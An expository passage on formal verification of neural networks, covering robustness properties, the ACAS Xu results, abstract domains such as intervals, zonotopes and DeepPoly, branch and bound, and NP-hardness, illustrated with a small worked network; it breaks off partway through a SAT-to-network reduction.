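# What formal verification of neural networks guarantees and what it leaves unexplained

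## Neural networks and the properties that can be proved about them

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to show that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. It grew out of program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Turing proved, one instruction at a time, that a short program always stops and returns the factorial of its input. His proof established functional correctness, which means that the program agrees with a mathematical definition of its task. Most tasks that people give to neural networks, such as recognising a cat in a photograph or translating English into Hindi, have no such definition, which is why people train networks for them instead of programming them.

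Verification researchers therefore try to prove more limited properties, such as particular things a network should always or never do. They have mostly studied stability under small changes to the input, because trained networks often lack it. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

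### The network as a formula

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple function, called the activation function, to every number in the result. The step from x to Wx + b is an affine map. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, so a trained network that uses ReLU is a single formula in which affine maps and ReLUs alternate.

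A classification network outputs one score per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the decision.

Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across the input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. For example, given four inputs and a kernel with weights a and b, the layer computes a·x1 + b·x2, a·x2 + b·x3 and a·x3 + b·x4. This is an affine map whose matrix has rows (a, b, 0, 0), (0, a, b, 0) and (0, 0, a, b). Half the entries are zero, and the rest repeat a and b. A method that can handle affine maps and ReLUs can therefore handle convolutions without any new theory.

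Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs:

```
z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)       z2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3*z2)     z4 = ReLU(-z1 + 2*z2)
y1 = z3                  y2 = -2*z3 - z4
```

At the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 both equal 1, so z3 = 4 and z4 = 1. The scores are y1 = 4 and y2 = −9, so the network assigns the input to the first class. At (0, 1) the scores are 1 and −2, which again gives the first class. At (−1, 0) every hidden unit is zero and the two scores tie at zero.

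### Properties and verdicts

A property, or specification, consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. It holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. For the small network, let the precondition be that x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and let the postcondition be y1 ≥ y2. This property holds because ReLU never returns a negative number, so z3 and z4 are at least zero. Then y1 = z3 is at least zero and y2 = −2·z3 − z4 is at most zero, so y1 ≥ y2.

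Such a shortcut rarely exists for networks of useful size, so verifiers, the programs that look for these proofs, usually search for a counterexample instead. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition, which here means an input in the square with y1 < y2. If no such input exists, the search problem is unsatisfiable and the property holds. A finding that the property holds for all inputs in the stated set is a certificate. If the search finds a counterexample, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input. A verifier can also fail to reach either result. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 when the attempt is inconclusive.

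A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it always gives a correct yes or no answer. A program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but not complete. Many practical verifiers are also sound but incomplete. They compute an enclosure of all the outputs the network could produce, and when the enclosure is too loose to fit inside the postcondition, they cannot determine whether the property holds.

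Complete verification can be slow. Each ReLU is in one of two states, passing its input on or returning zero, and once every state is known the network is affine and easy to analyse. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and in the worst case a complete verifier has to check them all. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that their method is sound and complete, but it timed out on five of their test queries.

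Soundness also needs care because many verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while computers run it in rounded floating-point arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard language for verification queries, in which a verifier may use real numbers only if the query's writer explicitly permits it and so accepts that rounding could make the result wrong.

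### Why testing is not enough

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test verifies one specific input and leaves the rest of the admissible set open. Random testing can easily miss a violation even in the small network, which has only two input variables, compared with thousands for a small photograph. Suppose the claim is that y1 never exceeds 5.9 on the square from −1 to 1. The claim is false, because y1 is 6 at the corner (1, −1). But the inputs that violate it all lie close to that corner, in a patch that covers 1/5,760 of the square. A tester who draws a thousand inputs at random will find no violation about 84% of the time.

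Testers can improve on random sampling with projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, which follows the slope of the scores towards a wrong answer. This attack can also miss counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark containing networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that such attacks have difficulty finding. The benchmark is meant to catch unsound verifiers, which would declare those networks safe.

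### Local robustness, safe radius and global robustness

Write F(x) for the network's decision at x. The network is locally robust at x, for a radius ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The inputs x′ that meet the condition form the perturbation ball around x, and its shape depends on the measure of distance. Under the most common measure, the maximum norm, an image lies in the ball if every pixel value is within ε of its value in x. In the terms used above, being in the ball is the precondition and the unchanged decision is the postcondition. Kwiatkowska and Zhang instead require the decision throughout the ball to equal the true label of x, so the network must also classify x correctly. The definition above requires only that the decision stay the same, so a network can satisfy it even if it misclassifies x and gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

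The maximal safe radius of an input x is the largest ε at which the decision still holds throughout the ball, which is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, but a proof at one radius gives a lower bound, and an adversarial example (an input in the ball with a different decision) gives an upper bound. Katz and colleagues used this approach on five arbitrary inputs to an aircraft network. For the first, they found an adversarial example at radius 0.05 and a proof at 0.025, so the safe radius lies between those values. Proofs for larger balls can take far longer. For the fifth input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

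Even a large safe radius covers only the inputs near one point. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as a main drawback of the local definition, because a result for the inputs that have been checked may not hold for others. Global robustness is meant to cover the whole input space by requiring that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same decision.

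Hardly any classifier can satisfy this requirement if it is taken literally. If a network ever uses two classes, there is a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close and still get different decisions. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, observe that only an "entirely degenerate" model can satisfy it. They therefore add an extra output by which the network abstains, and require only that no two inputs within ε get different real classes, so the network has to abstain on a strip of inputs between classes. Katz and colleagues compare scores instead of decisions, and require that when two inputs are close, each score differs by no more than a second constant. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) relaxes the requirement near decision boundaries by applying it only where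 the network is confident.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found the confidence-based definition of global robustness still too strict, since networks that seem secure can fail it. They proposed that a network need only classify two nearby inputs the same way when it is confident about both. There is no settled definition, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) ends its comparison by calling for one.

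Local and global robustness also differ in logical form. Local robustness fixes x in advance, so a counterexample is a single input. Global robustness leaves both inputs free, so a verifier has to reason about two runs of the network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats it as a relation between runs, which no statement about the outputs of one run can express. Using two copies of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs now range over the whole input space. Athavale and colleagues put the earlier limit for confidence-based global robustness at 15 ReLUs and report reaching 500, while tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons. The property in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers meaningless noise as well as meaningful images, because there is generally no formal description of the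 meaningful ones.

### A robust network that distinguishes nothing

The small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows that a network can satisfy all of these definitions and still classify poorly. The two-line proof that y1 ≥ y2 did not use the bounds on x1 and x2, so the inequality holds on the entire plane, and the second class never scores above the first. If ties go to the first class, the network makes the same decision for every input. It is then locally robust everywhere, at every radius, and its maximal safe radius is infinite. It is globally robust even in the literal sense, and is exactly the degenerate model that Leino and colleagues had in mind. If half the inputs in a test set belong to the second class, the network misclassifies that half, and its robustness certificates for those inputs are as valid as the others.

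Ties deserve more attention here than they usually get (Albarghouthi assumes there are none). This network's scores are equal whenever x1 ≤ −|x2|, which covers a quarter of the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If ties went to the second class instead, the same weights would produce a decision boundary, and the maximal safe radius at (1, 0) would drop from infinity to 1. The postcondition y1 ≥ y2 holds and y1 > y2 fails under either convention, so whoever writes the property has to decide which postcondition they need.

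Robustness is therefore different from both accuracy and correctness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang partly fix this problem by requiring the network to give the true label at the centre of the ball, so the small network fails at every input in the second class. But their definition still assumes that the true label is the same throughout the ball. If the true category changes inside the ball, a certificate of local robustness proves that the network misses the change. Leino and colleagues face the same difficulty with abstention, because a network that always abstains is globally robust by their definition. They address this by training for accuracy and robustness together and counting only the inputs on which a network achieves both.

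### Properties that constrain the output more closely

Robustness is popular partly because specifying it requires no knowledge of the task. Other properties require some, but they are closer to what a user wants from the network. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include most kinds of properties in use.

An output-range property bounds a score over a set of inputs. In the small network, for example, y1 lies between 0 and 6 on the square. In a benchmark of two-input networks, the task is similarly to determine whether the output stays on one side of a given number for all inputs between −2 and 2. These properties have a practical use in databases, where some systems replace an index with a network that predicts where a record lies, and the property bounds the prediction's error.

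Monotonicity is the requirement that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The score y1 is monotone in x1, since raising x1 can only raise z1 and z2. It is not monotone in x2, because moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lowers y1 from 4 to 2. Networks that estimate how many records a database query will return should be monotone, as should networks that choose a video stream's bitrate. In its general form, monotonicity compares two runs of the network, as global robustness does, so Roy and colleagues let a query declare the same network twice.

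If-then rules restrict the output for a meaningful range of inputs. For example, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate a mechanical component's remaining useful life from sensor readings. Each rule states that if the readings lie within given ranges, the estimate must also lie within a given range.

Properties over a whole state space come from control engineering, where the input is the state of a machine, such as its position and speed. One benchmark covers nine control tasks, each with a network that acts as a safety certificate, a function meant to mark states from which the controlled system stays safe. The verifier must show, for every state within the bounds, that the marked states respect the safety constraint and that the system never leaves them once inside. The network being verified also contains the control policy and a model of the machine's motion, so the proof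 covers behaviour over time, but how well it applies to the real machine depends on the model's accuracy.

### ACAS Xu: properties with physical meaning

The best-known example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory for it. They explored replacing the table with neural networks of less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype.

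Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (five values) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values) determine which of 45 networks to use. Every network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Since each input is a distance, an angle or a speed, an engineer can read a precondition as a situation in the air. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, and their 2017 results follow.

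| Property | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | Holds on 41 networks, time ran out on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | Fails on 35 networks, holds on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, approaching | Clear of conflict is not the best advisory | Holds on 42 networks |
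| 4 | Intruder straight ahead at the same distance, moving away but slower | Clear of conflict is not the best advisory | Holds on 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder at 250 to 400 feet, approaching from the left | Strong right is best | Holds (1 network) |
| 6 | Intruder at 12,000 feet or more, well off the nose | Clear of conflict is best | Holds (1 network) |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn is best | Time ran out (1 network) |
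| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left is best | Fails (1 network) |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left is best | Holds (1 network) |
| 10 | Intruder at 36,000 feet or more | Clear of conflict is best | Holds (1 network) |

Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could have missed a bad advisory between the simulated points. The proof of Property 5 rules out a bad advisory for every combination of distance, angle, heading and speed in the property's range.

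The counterexample to property 8 confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but after a closer look the networks' behaviour was judged acceptable and the fault lay in the property. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the aircraft was already turning, the "clear of conflict" advisory can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

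A verifier cannot detect that kind of error, because it takes the property as given. Even where the ten properties hold, they do not show that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That claim concerns how two aircraft move over time, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work.

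## Abstract interpretation and how it proves a property

The precondition of a typical property admits too many inputs to run the network on each one. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8 with 84 nearly white pixels, each of which an attacker may brighten by any amount. If the pixel values are 64-bit numbers, the attacker can produce more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images. The paper's verifier, also called AI2, proved in a single pass that a convolutional network classifies all of them as an 8. It used abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Cousot and Cousot developed for ordinary software (*Abstract interpretation*, 1977).

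### Running a network on enclosures

Abstract interpretation runs a program once on a description of many values, instead of many times on single values. Suppose the description of a number is its sign. The sign of a product follows from the signs of its factors, so multiplication loses no information. But the sum of a positive and a negative number can have any sign, so the analysis returns "any sign", which is correct but uninformative. Cousot and Cousot presented their theory as a unified approach to program analyses that had seemed unrelated. Part of the theory deals with loops, which may repeat any number of times. Verifiers for feed-forward networks don't need that part because these networks have no loops.

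In a network the values are lists of numbers, and the descriptions are geometric shapes that enclose them. An abstract domain is a family of such shapes, simple enough for a computer to store and manipulate. An abstract transformer is the version of a layer that works on shapes. It takes one shape and returns another, which must contain everything the layer can produce from points in the first. If f is the layer, S is a shape and f# is the transformer, the requirement is

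f(x) ∈ f#(S) for every x in S.

A transformer that meets this requirement is sound. The returned shape may also contain points that the layer never produces, which makes it an over-approximation. If every layer has a sound transformer, applying the transformers in order gives a final shape that contains every output the network can produce from the starting shape. Albarghouthi describes this as executing the network on an infinite set of inputs.

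To prove a property, a verifier encloses the precondition in a shape, passes the shape through all the layers, and checks whether the final shape lies inside the postcondition. If it does, the property holds for every input that satisfies the precondition, because the final shape contains all the outputs the network can produce from those inputs.

### Intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra

The simplest useful domain is the interval domain, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number. In several dimensions, its shapes are boxes. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and subtracting the second from the first gives [a − d, b − c]. Interval arithmetic is very fast, but it doesn't record how values depend on each other. If x lies in [0, 1], it computes x − x as [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0. The problem is severe in networks because all the neurons in a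 layer take their inputs from the same earlier neurons.

Zonotopes solve the problem for affine maps. A zonotope writes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

x_i = c_i0 + c_i1·e1 + c_i2·e2 + … + c_im·em

If x lies in [0, 1], a zonotope represents it as 0.5 + 0.5·e1, where e1 ranges over [−1, 1]. Then x − x is (0.5 + 0.5·e1) − (0.5 + 0.5·e1), which is exactly 0. An affine map turns expressions of this form into others of the same form, so the analysis loses no precision there. Geometrically, a zonotope is a convex shape with flat sides, symmetric about its centre, such as a parallelogram.

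The polyhedra domain does not require this symmetry and allows any set of linear inequalities. Gehr and colleagues compare the three domains on four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and an affine map whose first output is 2·x1 − x2. The goal is to prove that this output is at least −2.

| Enclosure of the four points | Integer points inside | Lower limit on 2·x1 − x2 | Claim proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
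| Box | 9 | −3 | No |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 | Yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 | Yes |
| The points themselves | 4 | −1 | |

The box fails because it includes the point (0, 3), which isn't one of the four. The polyhedron gives the exact answer here, but general polyhedra can need exponentially many inequalities as the analysis proceeds, so they can't be used for networks with thousands of neurons.

### Enclosing a ReLU

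The verifier must also handle the ReLUs between the affine maps. Suppose it has established that the input t to some ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is linear over the whole range, and the verifier loses no precision. The verifier has to approximate only when l is negative and u is positive, because the ReLU bends at 0, which is then inside the range. Such a neuron is called unstable.

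Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the standard relaxation for an unstable neuron, which encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

α·t ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points never passes below it. The lower line, α·t, goes through the origin and never passes above the graph, because α·t is at most t when t is positive and at most 0 when t is negative.

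For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5·t + 1. It matches the ReLU at both ends of the range, and its error is largest at t = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 and the line gives 1. The result of the worked example below depends on this error.

### What AI2, DeepPoly and CROWN added

In AI2, Gehr and colleagues treated each ReLU as a choice between two affine maps instead of using this relaxation. AI2 cuts the incoming shape at t = 0, leaves the positive piece unchanged, sets t to 0 in the negative piece, and then encloses both results in one new shape. Program analysts call the cut a meet and the enclosing step a join. AI2 only requires a domain to support these two operations and affine maps, so Gehr and colleagues could take boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from an existing software library.

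Cutting and merging lose precision, because a piece of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope and the verifier has to enclose it in a larger one. In one of Gehr and colleagues' examples, the shape that comes out of a ReLU still contains negative values, so AI2 can't prove that the output is at least 0, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. Gehr and colleagues reduced the loss by having AI2 keep a limited number of separate zonotopes instead of merging them all, which let it prove stronger robustness properties.

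A convolution is an affine map, so AI2 can flatten the image into a list of numbers and apply the affine transformer unchanged. Many convolutional networks also contain max-pooling layers, which divide an image into small blocks and keep only the largest value in each. AI2 splits a 2 × 2 block into four cases, one for each value that could be the largest. The first case, for example, requires x1 to be at least x2, x3 and x4. AI2 cuts the shape by each condition, keeps the largest value, and merges the four results. Max-pooling can also be rewritten using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), which needs no new transformer but adds ReLUs that may be unstable. Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to analyse convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. They reported that no earlier sound verifier could handle convolutional networks.

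The same group's next system was DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ kept zonotopes but replaced AI2's general-purpose treatment of activation functions with approximations tailored to networks. It also handled the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and accounted for floating-point rounding errors.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) went further and introduced DeepPoly, a domain designed for networks. DeepPoly stores an interval for each variable, along with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound written in terms of earlier variables. A network with n variables therefore needs only 2n linear constraints. Allowing only one lower bound loses precision at each unstable ReLU, because the tightest convex enclosure of the ReLU is a triangle with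 two lower edges, the lines 0 and t. DeepPoly keeps whichever line leaves the smaller area, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and t otherwise, so α in the formula above is either 0 or 1. DeepPoly also has its own transformer for max-pooling.

The linear bounds can prove a property even when the intervals can't. In Singh and colleagues' example, one score ranges from 1 to 5.5 and the other from 0 to 2. These ranges overlap, so the intervals don't show which class wins. But DeepPoly also records that the first score equals a + b + 1 and the second equals b, where a and b are outputs of the last hidden layer. The difference is a + 1, and a is never negative, so the first class always wins by at least 1.

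CROWN approaches the same problem from optimisation. To find the largest value that a score can take in a perturbation ball, it replaces each activation function with a pair of linear bounds and substitutes these bounds through the layers until the score has a bound in terms of the input alone. The maximum of a linear function over a ball has a closed formula, so no search is necessary. For the maximum norm, the largest value of w·x + b in a ball with centre c and radius ε is

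w·c + b + ε·(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|).

CROWN and DeepPoly therefore do much the same calculation, although CROWN is described as optimisation and DeepPoly as abstract interpretation. In a later generalisation of CROWN, α can take any value between 0 and 1, and the verifier can adjust it separately for each neuron to make the final bound as tight as possible. This works because every choice of α is sound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

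All of these methods enclose the values that pass through a fixed network. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) instead encloses the weights and merges neurons to obtain a smaller network whose possible outputs include those of the original.

### A worked example

The small network from the previous section shows how much the choice of domain matters. Its first score is y1 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2), where z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The precondition is again that x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and the postcondition is now that y1 is at most 6.5.

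With intervals, the calculation goes as follows:

```
x1 + x2    lies in [-2, 2]    so z1 lies in [0, 2]
x1 - x2    lies in [-2, 2]    so z2 lies in [0, 2]
z1 + 3*z2  lies in [0 + 3*0, 2 + 3*2] = [0, 8]
y1         lies in [0, 8]
```

The upper limit of 8 exceeds 6.5, so the proof fails. But no input makes y1 equal 8. That would require z1 and z2 to both be 2, and z1 is 2 only at the corner (1, 1), while z2 is 2 only at (1, −1).

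Linear bounds keep x1 and x2 in the formulas and so retain part of this information. Both inner ReLUs are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line for each is 0.5·t + 1:

```
z1 <= 0.5*(x1 + x2) + 1
z2 <= 0.5*(x1 - x2) + 1

z1 + 3*z2 <= (0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2 + 1) + (1.5*x1 - 1.5*x2 + 3)
           = 2*x1 - x2 + 4
```

The x2 terms partly cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. Since z1 and z2 are never negative, neither is z1 + 3·z2, so the outer ReLU returns it unchanged and y1 ≤ 2·x1 − x2 + 4. The right-hand side is largest at (1, −1), where it equals 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. This bound is tighter than 8 but still above 6.5, so the proof fails again.

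Zonotopes do no better here. A zonotope can't represent a triangle, because a triangle has no centre of symmetry. It can enclose each inner ReLU between the parallel lines 0.5·t and 0.5·t + 1, adding one new noise term per ReLU. Then z1 + 3·z2 becomes 2·x1 − x2 + 2 + 0.5·e3 + 1.5·e4, which ranges from −3 to 7. The upper limit is still 7, and the lower limit is worse than the 0 that the intervals gave.

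When a weight is negative, the upper bound on the output depends on the lower bound of the input, and vice versa. For example, the other neuron in the second hidden layer receives −z1 + 2·z2. To bound that quantity from above, the verifier can use 0 as the lower bound on z1. This gives −z1 + 2·z2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2, which is at most 4. That matches the upper end of the range of −2 to 4 that Kwiatkowska and Zhang derive for this neuron.

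How tight the bounds must be depends on the property. Interval bounds are too loose to prove y1 ≤ 6.5, but they are enough to prove the earlier property that y1 ≥ y2. They put y1 between 0 and 8, and y2 = −2·z3 − z4 between −2·8 − 4 = −20 and 0, so y1 is never below 0 and y2 is never above 0.

### What a failed proof means

Neither failed attempt showed that y1 can exceed 6.5, because 8 and 7 are upper limits that y1 may never reach. Patrick Cousot's online overview, *Abstract Interpretation*, calls it a "false alarm" when an analysis reports a possible violation that never occurs.

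The verifier can also run the network at (1, −1), the input where the bound is highest. There z1 is 0 and z2 is 2, so y1 is 6 and this input is not a counterexample. The maximum of y1 therefore lies between 6 and 7. The verdict at this stage must be "unknown", because neither the failed proof nor this single test shows whether the network is safe.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can make progress by looking at where the error came from. At (1, −1), x1 − x2 equals 2, which is the end of its range, so the upper line for z2 is exact there. But x1 + x2 equals 0, where the upper line for z1 is too high by 1. The whole gap between 7 and 6 therefore comes from z1. The remedy is to split the problem according to the sign of x1 + x2, so that z1 no longer needs an approximation:

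```
Case 1: x1 + x2 >= 0, so z1 = x1 + x2
  z1 + 3*z2 <= (x1 + x2) + (1.5*x1 - 1.5*x2 + 3)
             = 2.5*x1 - 0.5*x2 + 3
  largest at (1, -1):  2.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 6

Case 2: x1 + x2 <= 0, so z1 = 0
  z1 + 3*z2 <= 0 + (1.5*x1 - 1.5*x2 + 3)
             = 1.5*x1 - 1.5*x2 + 3
  largest at (1, -1):  1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 6
```

The bound on z2 is the same as before, because x1 − x2 still ranges from −2 to 2 in each half of the square. Every input in the square belongs to at least one of the two cases, so y1 is at most 6 everywhere and the property holds. The network returns 6 at (1, −1), so 6 is the exact maximum.

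Verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, initially just the original problem. It takes a case from the list and computes a bound. If the bound proves the property, the case is closed. Otherwise the verifier runs the network on an input from the case that seems likely to violate the property. If the input does violate it, the search ends with a counterexample. If not, the verifier splits the case in two and adds both parts to the list. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property. Random testing usually fails to refute the earlier claim that y1 is at most 5.9, but branch and bound refutes it with the first test run, at (1, −1).

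Splitting turns an incomplete method into a complete one because each split on a ReLU removes one approximation. After at most n splits along any one branch of cases, a network with n ReLUs is affine on the remaining inputs. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising linear functions under linear constraints, then finds the exact maximum and an input that attains it. This either proves the property for that case or gives a real counterexample, so no case is left "unknown". Cousot's overview points out that complete tools are impossible for computer programs in general, because the underlying problem is undecidable. This result doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because they have no loops and only finitely many cases.

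This argument requires the bounds to become exact once every ReLU has been split, and plain interval bounds don't. If a verifier splits on both inner ReLUs and considers the case where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0, intervals still put z1 and z2 between 0 and 2, and the upper limit on y1 is still 8. The verifier could not lower that limit by splitting further, because no ReLUs would be left to split.

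The order of the splits matters too. If the verifier had first split on the sign of x1 − x2, the bound for the case where x1 − x2 is at least 0 would have been 3.5·x1 − 2.5·x2 + 1, which is again 7 at (1, −1) because z1 still has its loose upper line. The verifier would have had to split on x1 + x2 as well and close three cases instead of two. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, a series of poor choices can make the search unmanageable. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a heuristic called BaBSR, which estimates how much each split would improve the bound and chooses the best one. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, splits on a ReLU only after repeatedly failing to repair a violation of that ReLU's constraint.

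A verifier can also split the inputs. It cuts the square into smaller boxes, which shortens the range of every neuron and so tightens every relaxation. In the example, consider a box that touches the corner (1, −1) and has sides of length a and b. The linear bound on y1 in this box is

6 + ab/(a + b).

For the whole square, a and b are both 2 and the bound is 7. Cutting the square in half at x1 = 0 lowers the bound to 6.67, which is still too high. Cutting it into quarters gives a bound of 6.5 for the quarter at the corner and at most 4 for the others, which is just low enough. But if the claim were that y1 is at most 6, no number of such cuts would prove it, because the box at the corner always has positive sides, so its bound exceeds 6. The split on x1 + x2 proves that claim in one step.

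Splitting inputs works best when only a few inputs vary. The verifier ReluVal splits inputs, using the slope of the output with respect to each input to decide where to cut. Singh and colleagues used a related method to prove that a classifier keeps its decision when someone rotates an image. Rotation changes many pixels but depends on only one number, the angle. A single enclosure of all the rotated images is too loose, so they divided the range of angles into small pieces and ran DeepPoly on each. They believed this was the first proof of robustness to rotation.

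Other complete methods give the entire problem to a general-purpose solver, and the relaxation reappears there. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show how to encode an unstable ReLU with output z exactly, using a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

```
z >= 0        z <= u*δ
z >= t        z <= t - l*(1 - δ)
```

If δ is 0, these constraints force z to be 0, and if δ is 1, they force z to equal t. The solver searches over the values of δ, which amounts to splitting on the sign of t. If δ may instead take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible z is u·(t − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the relaxation. The encoding needs l and u before the solver starts, so even exact methods rely on the quickly computed bounds described above and run faster when those bounds are tight.

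### Verdicts between yes and no

Since splitting can take a lot of computation, some researchers try to prove something weaker from a bound that is too loose to prove the original property. In *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) give the example of a robot that reads road signs. For a slightly altered image, the verifier puts the score for "stop" between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so an incomplete verifier returns "unknown". But if every other sign scores lower, the verifier has still shown that the robot will read the sign as "stop" or "yield", and never as, say, a 50 mph speed limit.

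Marzari and colleagues propose that an analyst first arrange the possible outputs in a hierarchy where, for example, "stop" and "yield" both belong to a group of safety-critical signs. If the verifier can't prove the exact class but can prove that the output stays within the group, it returns "abstract safe". The robot's designers can then add a fallback, such as slowing down and stopping whenever the robot detects any sign in the group.

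This can save work, because a verifier may stop splitting once it has established the group, but in the worst case the problem is as hard as before. Marzari and colleagues also used the hierarchy to rank attacks on a robot that cooperates with people in a simulated home, by how many levels each attack violated. A conventional verifier would have marked all of these attacks as violations without ranking them.

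"Abstract safe" is still an ordinary guarantee, since "the output is stop or yield" is a postcondition. It does not establish whether the network ever confuses the two signs, because the overlap could come entirely from loose bounds. The analyst also decides which mistakes to group together, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge. Without the fallback, a robot whose network is verified as "abstract safe" might still read a stop sign as a yield sign and drive through a junction where it should have stopped.

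## How far verifiers reach and how far their verdicts can be trusted

Branch and bound can settle any property of a ReLU network given enough time, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU the verifier splits. No known method avoids this growth on all networks, because exact verification is NP-complete.

### Why exact verification is hard

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Whether a property has a counterexample is a problem in NP, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades without success, and most think none exists.

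Katz and colleagues gave a proof in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired some flaws in that proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

The proof translates logic formulas into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, SAT ReLU, whose networks come from such formulas. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. Here is one construction of that size, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

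```
"x1 or x2 or x3"           becomes  ReLU(1 - x1 - x2 - x3)
"not x1 or not x2 or x3"   becomes  ReLU(x1 + x2 - x3 - 1)

y1 = 1 - (sum of all the clause units)
y2 = sum over all inputs of  ReLU(x) - ReLU(2*x - 1)
```

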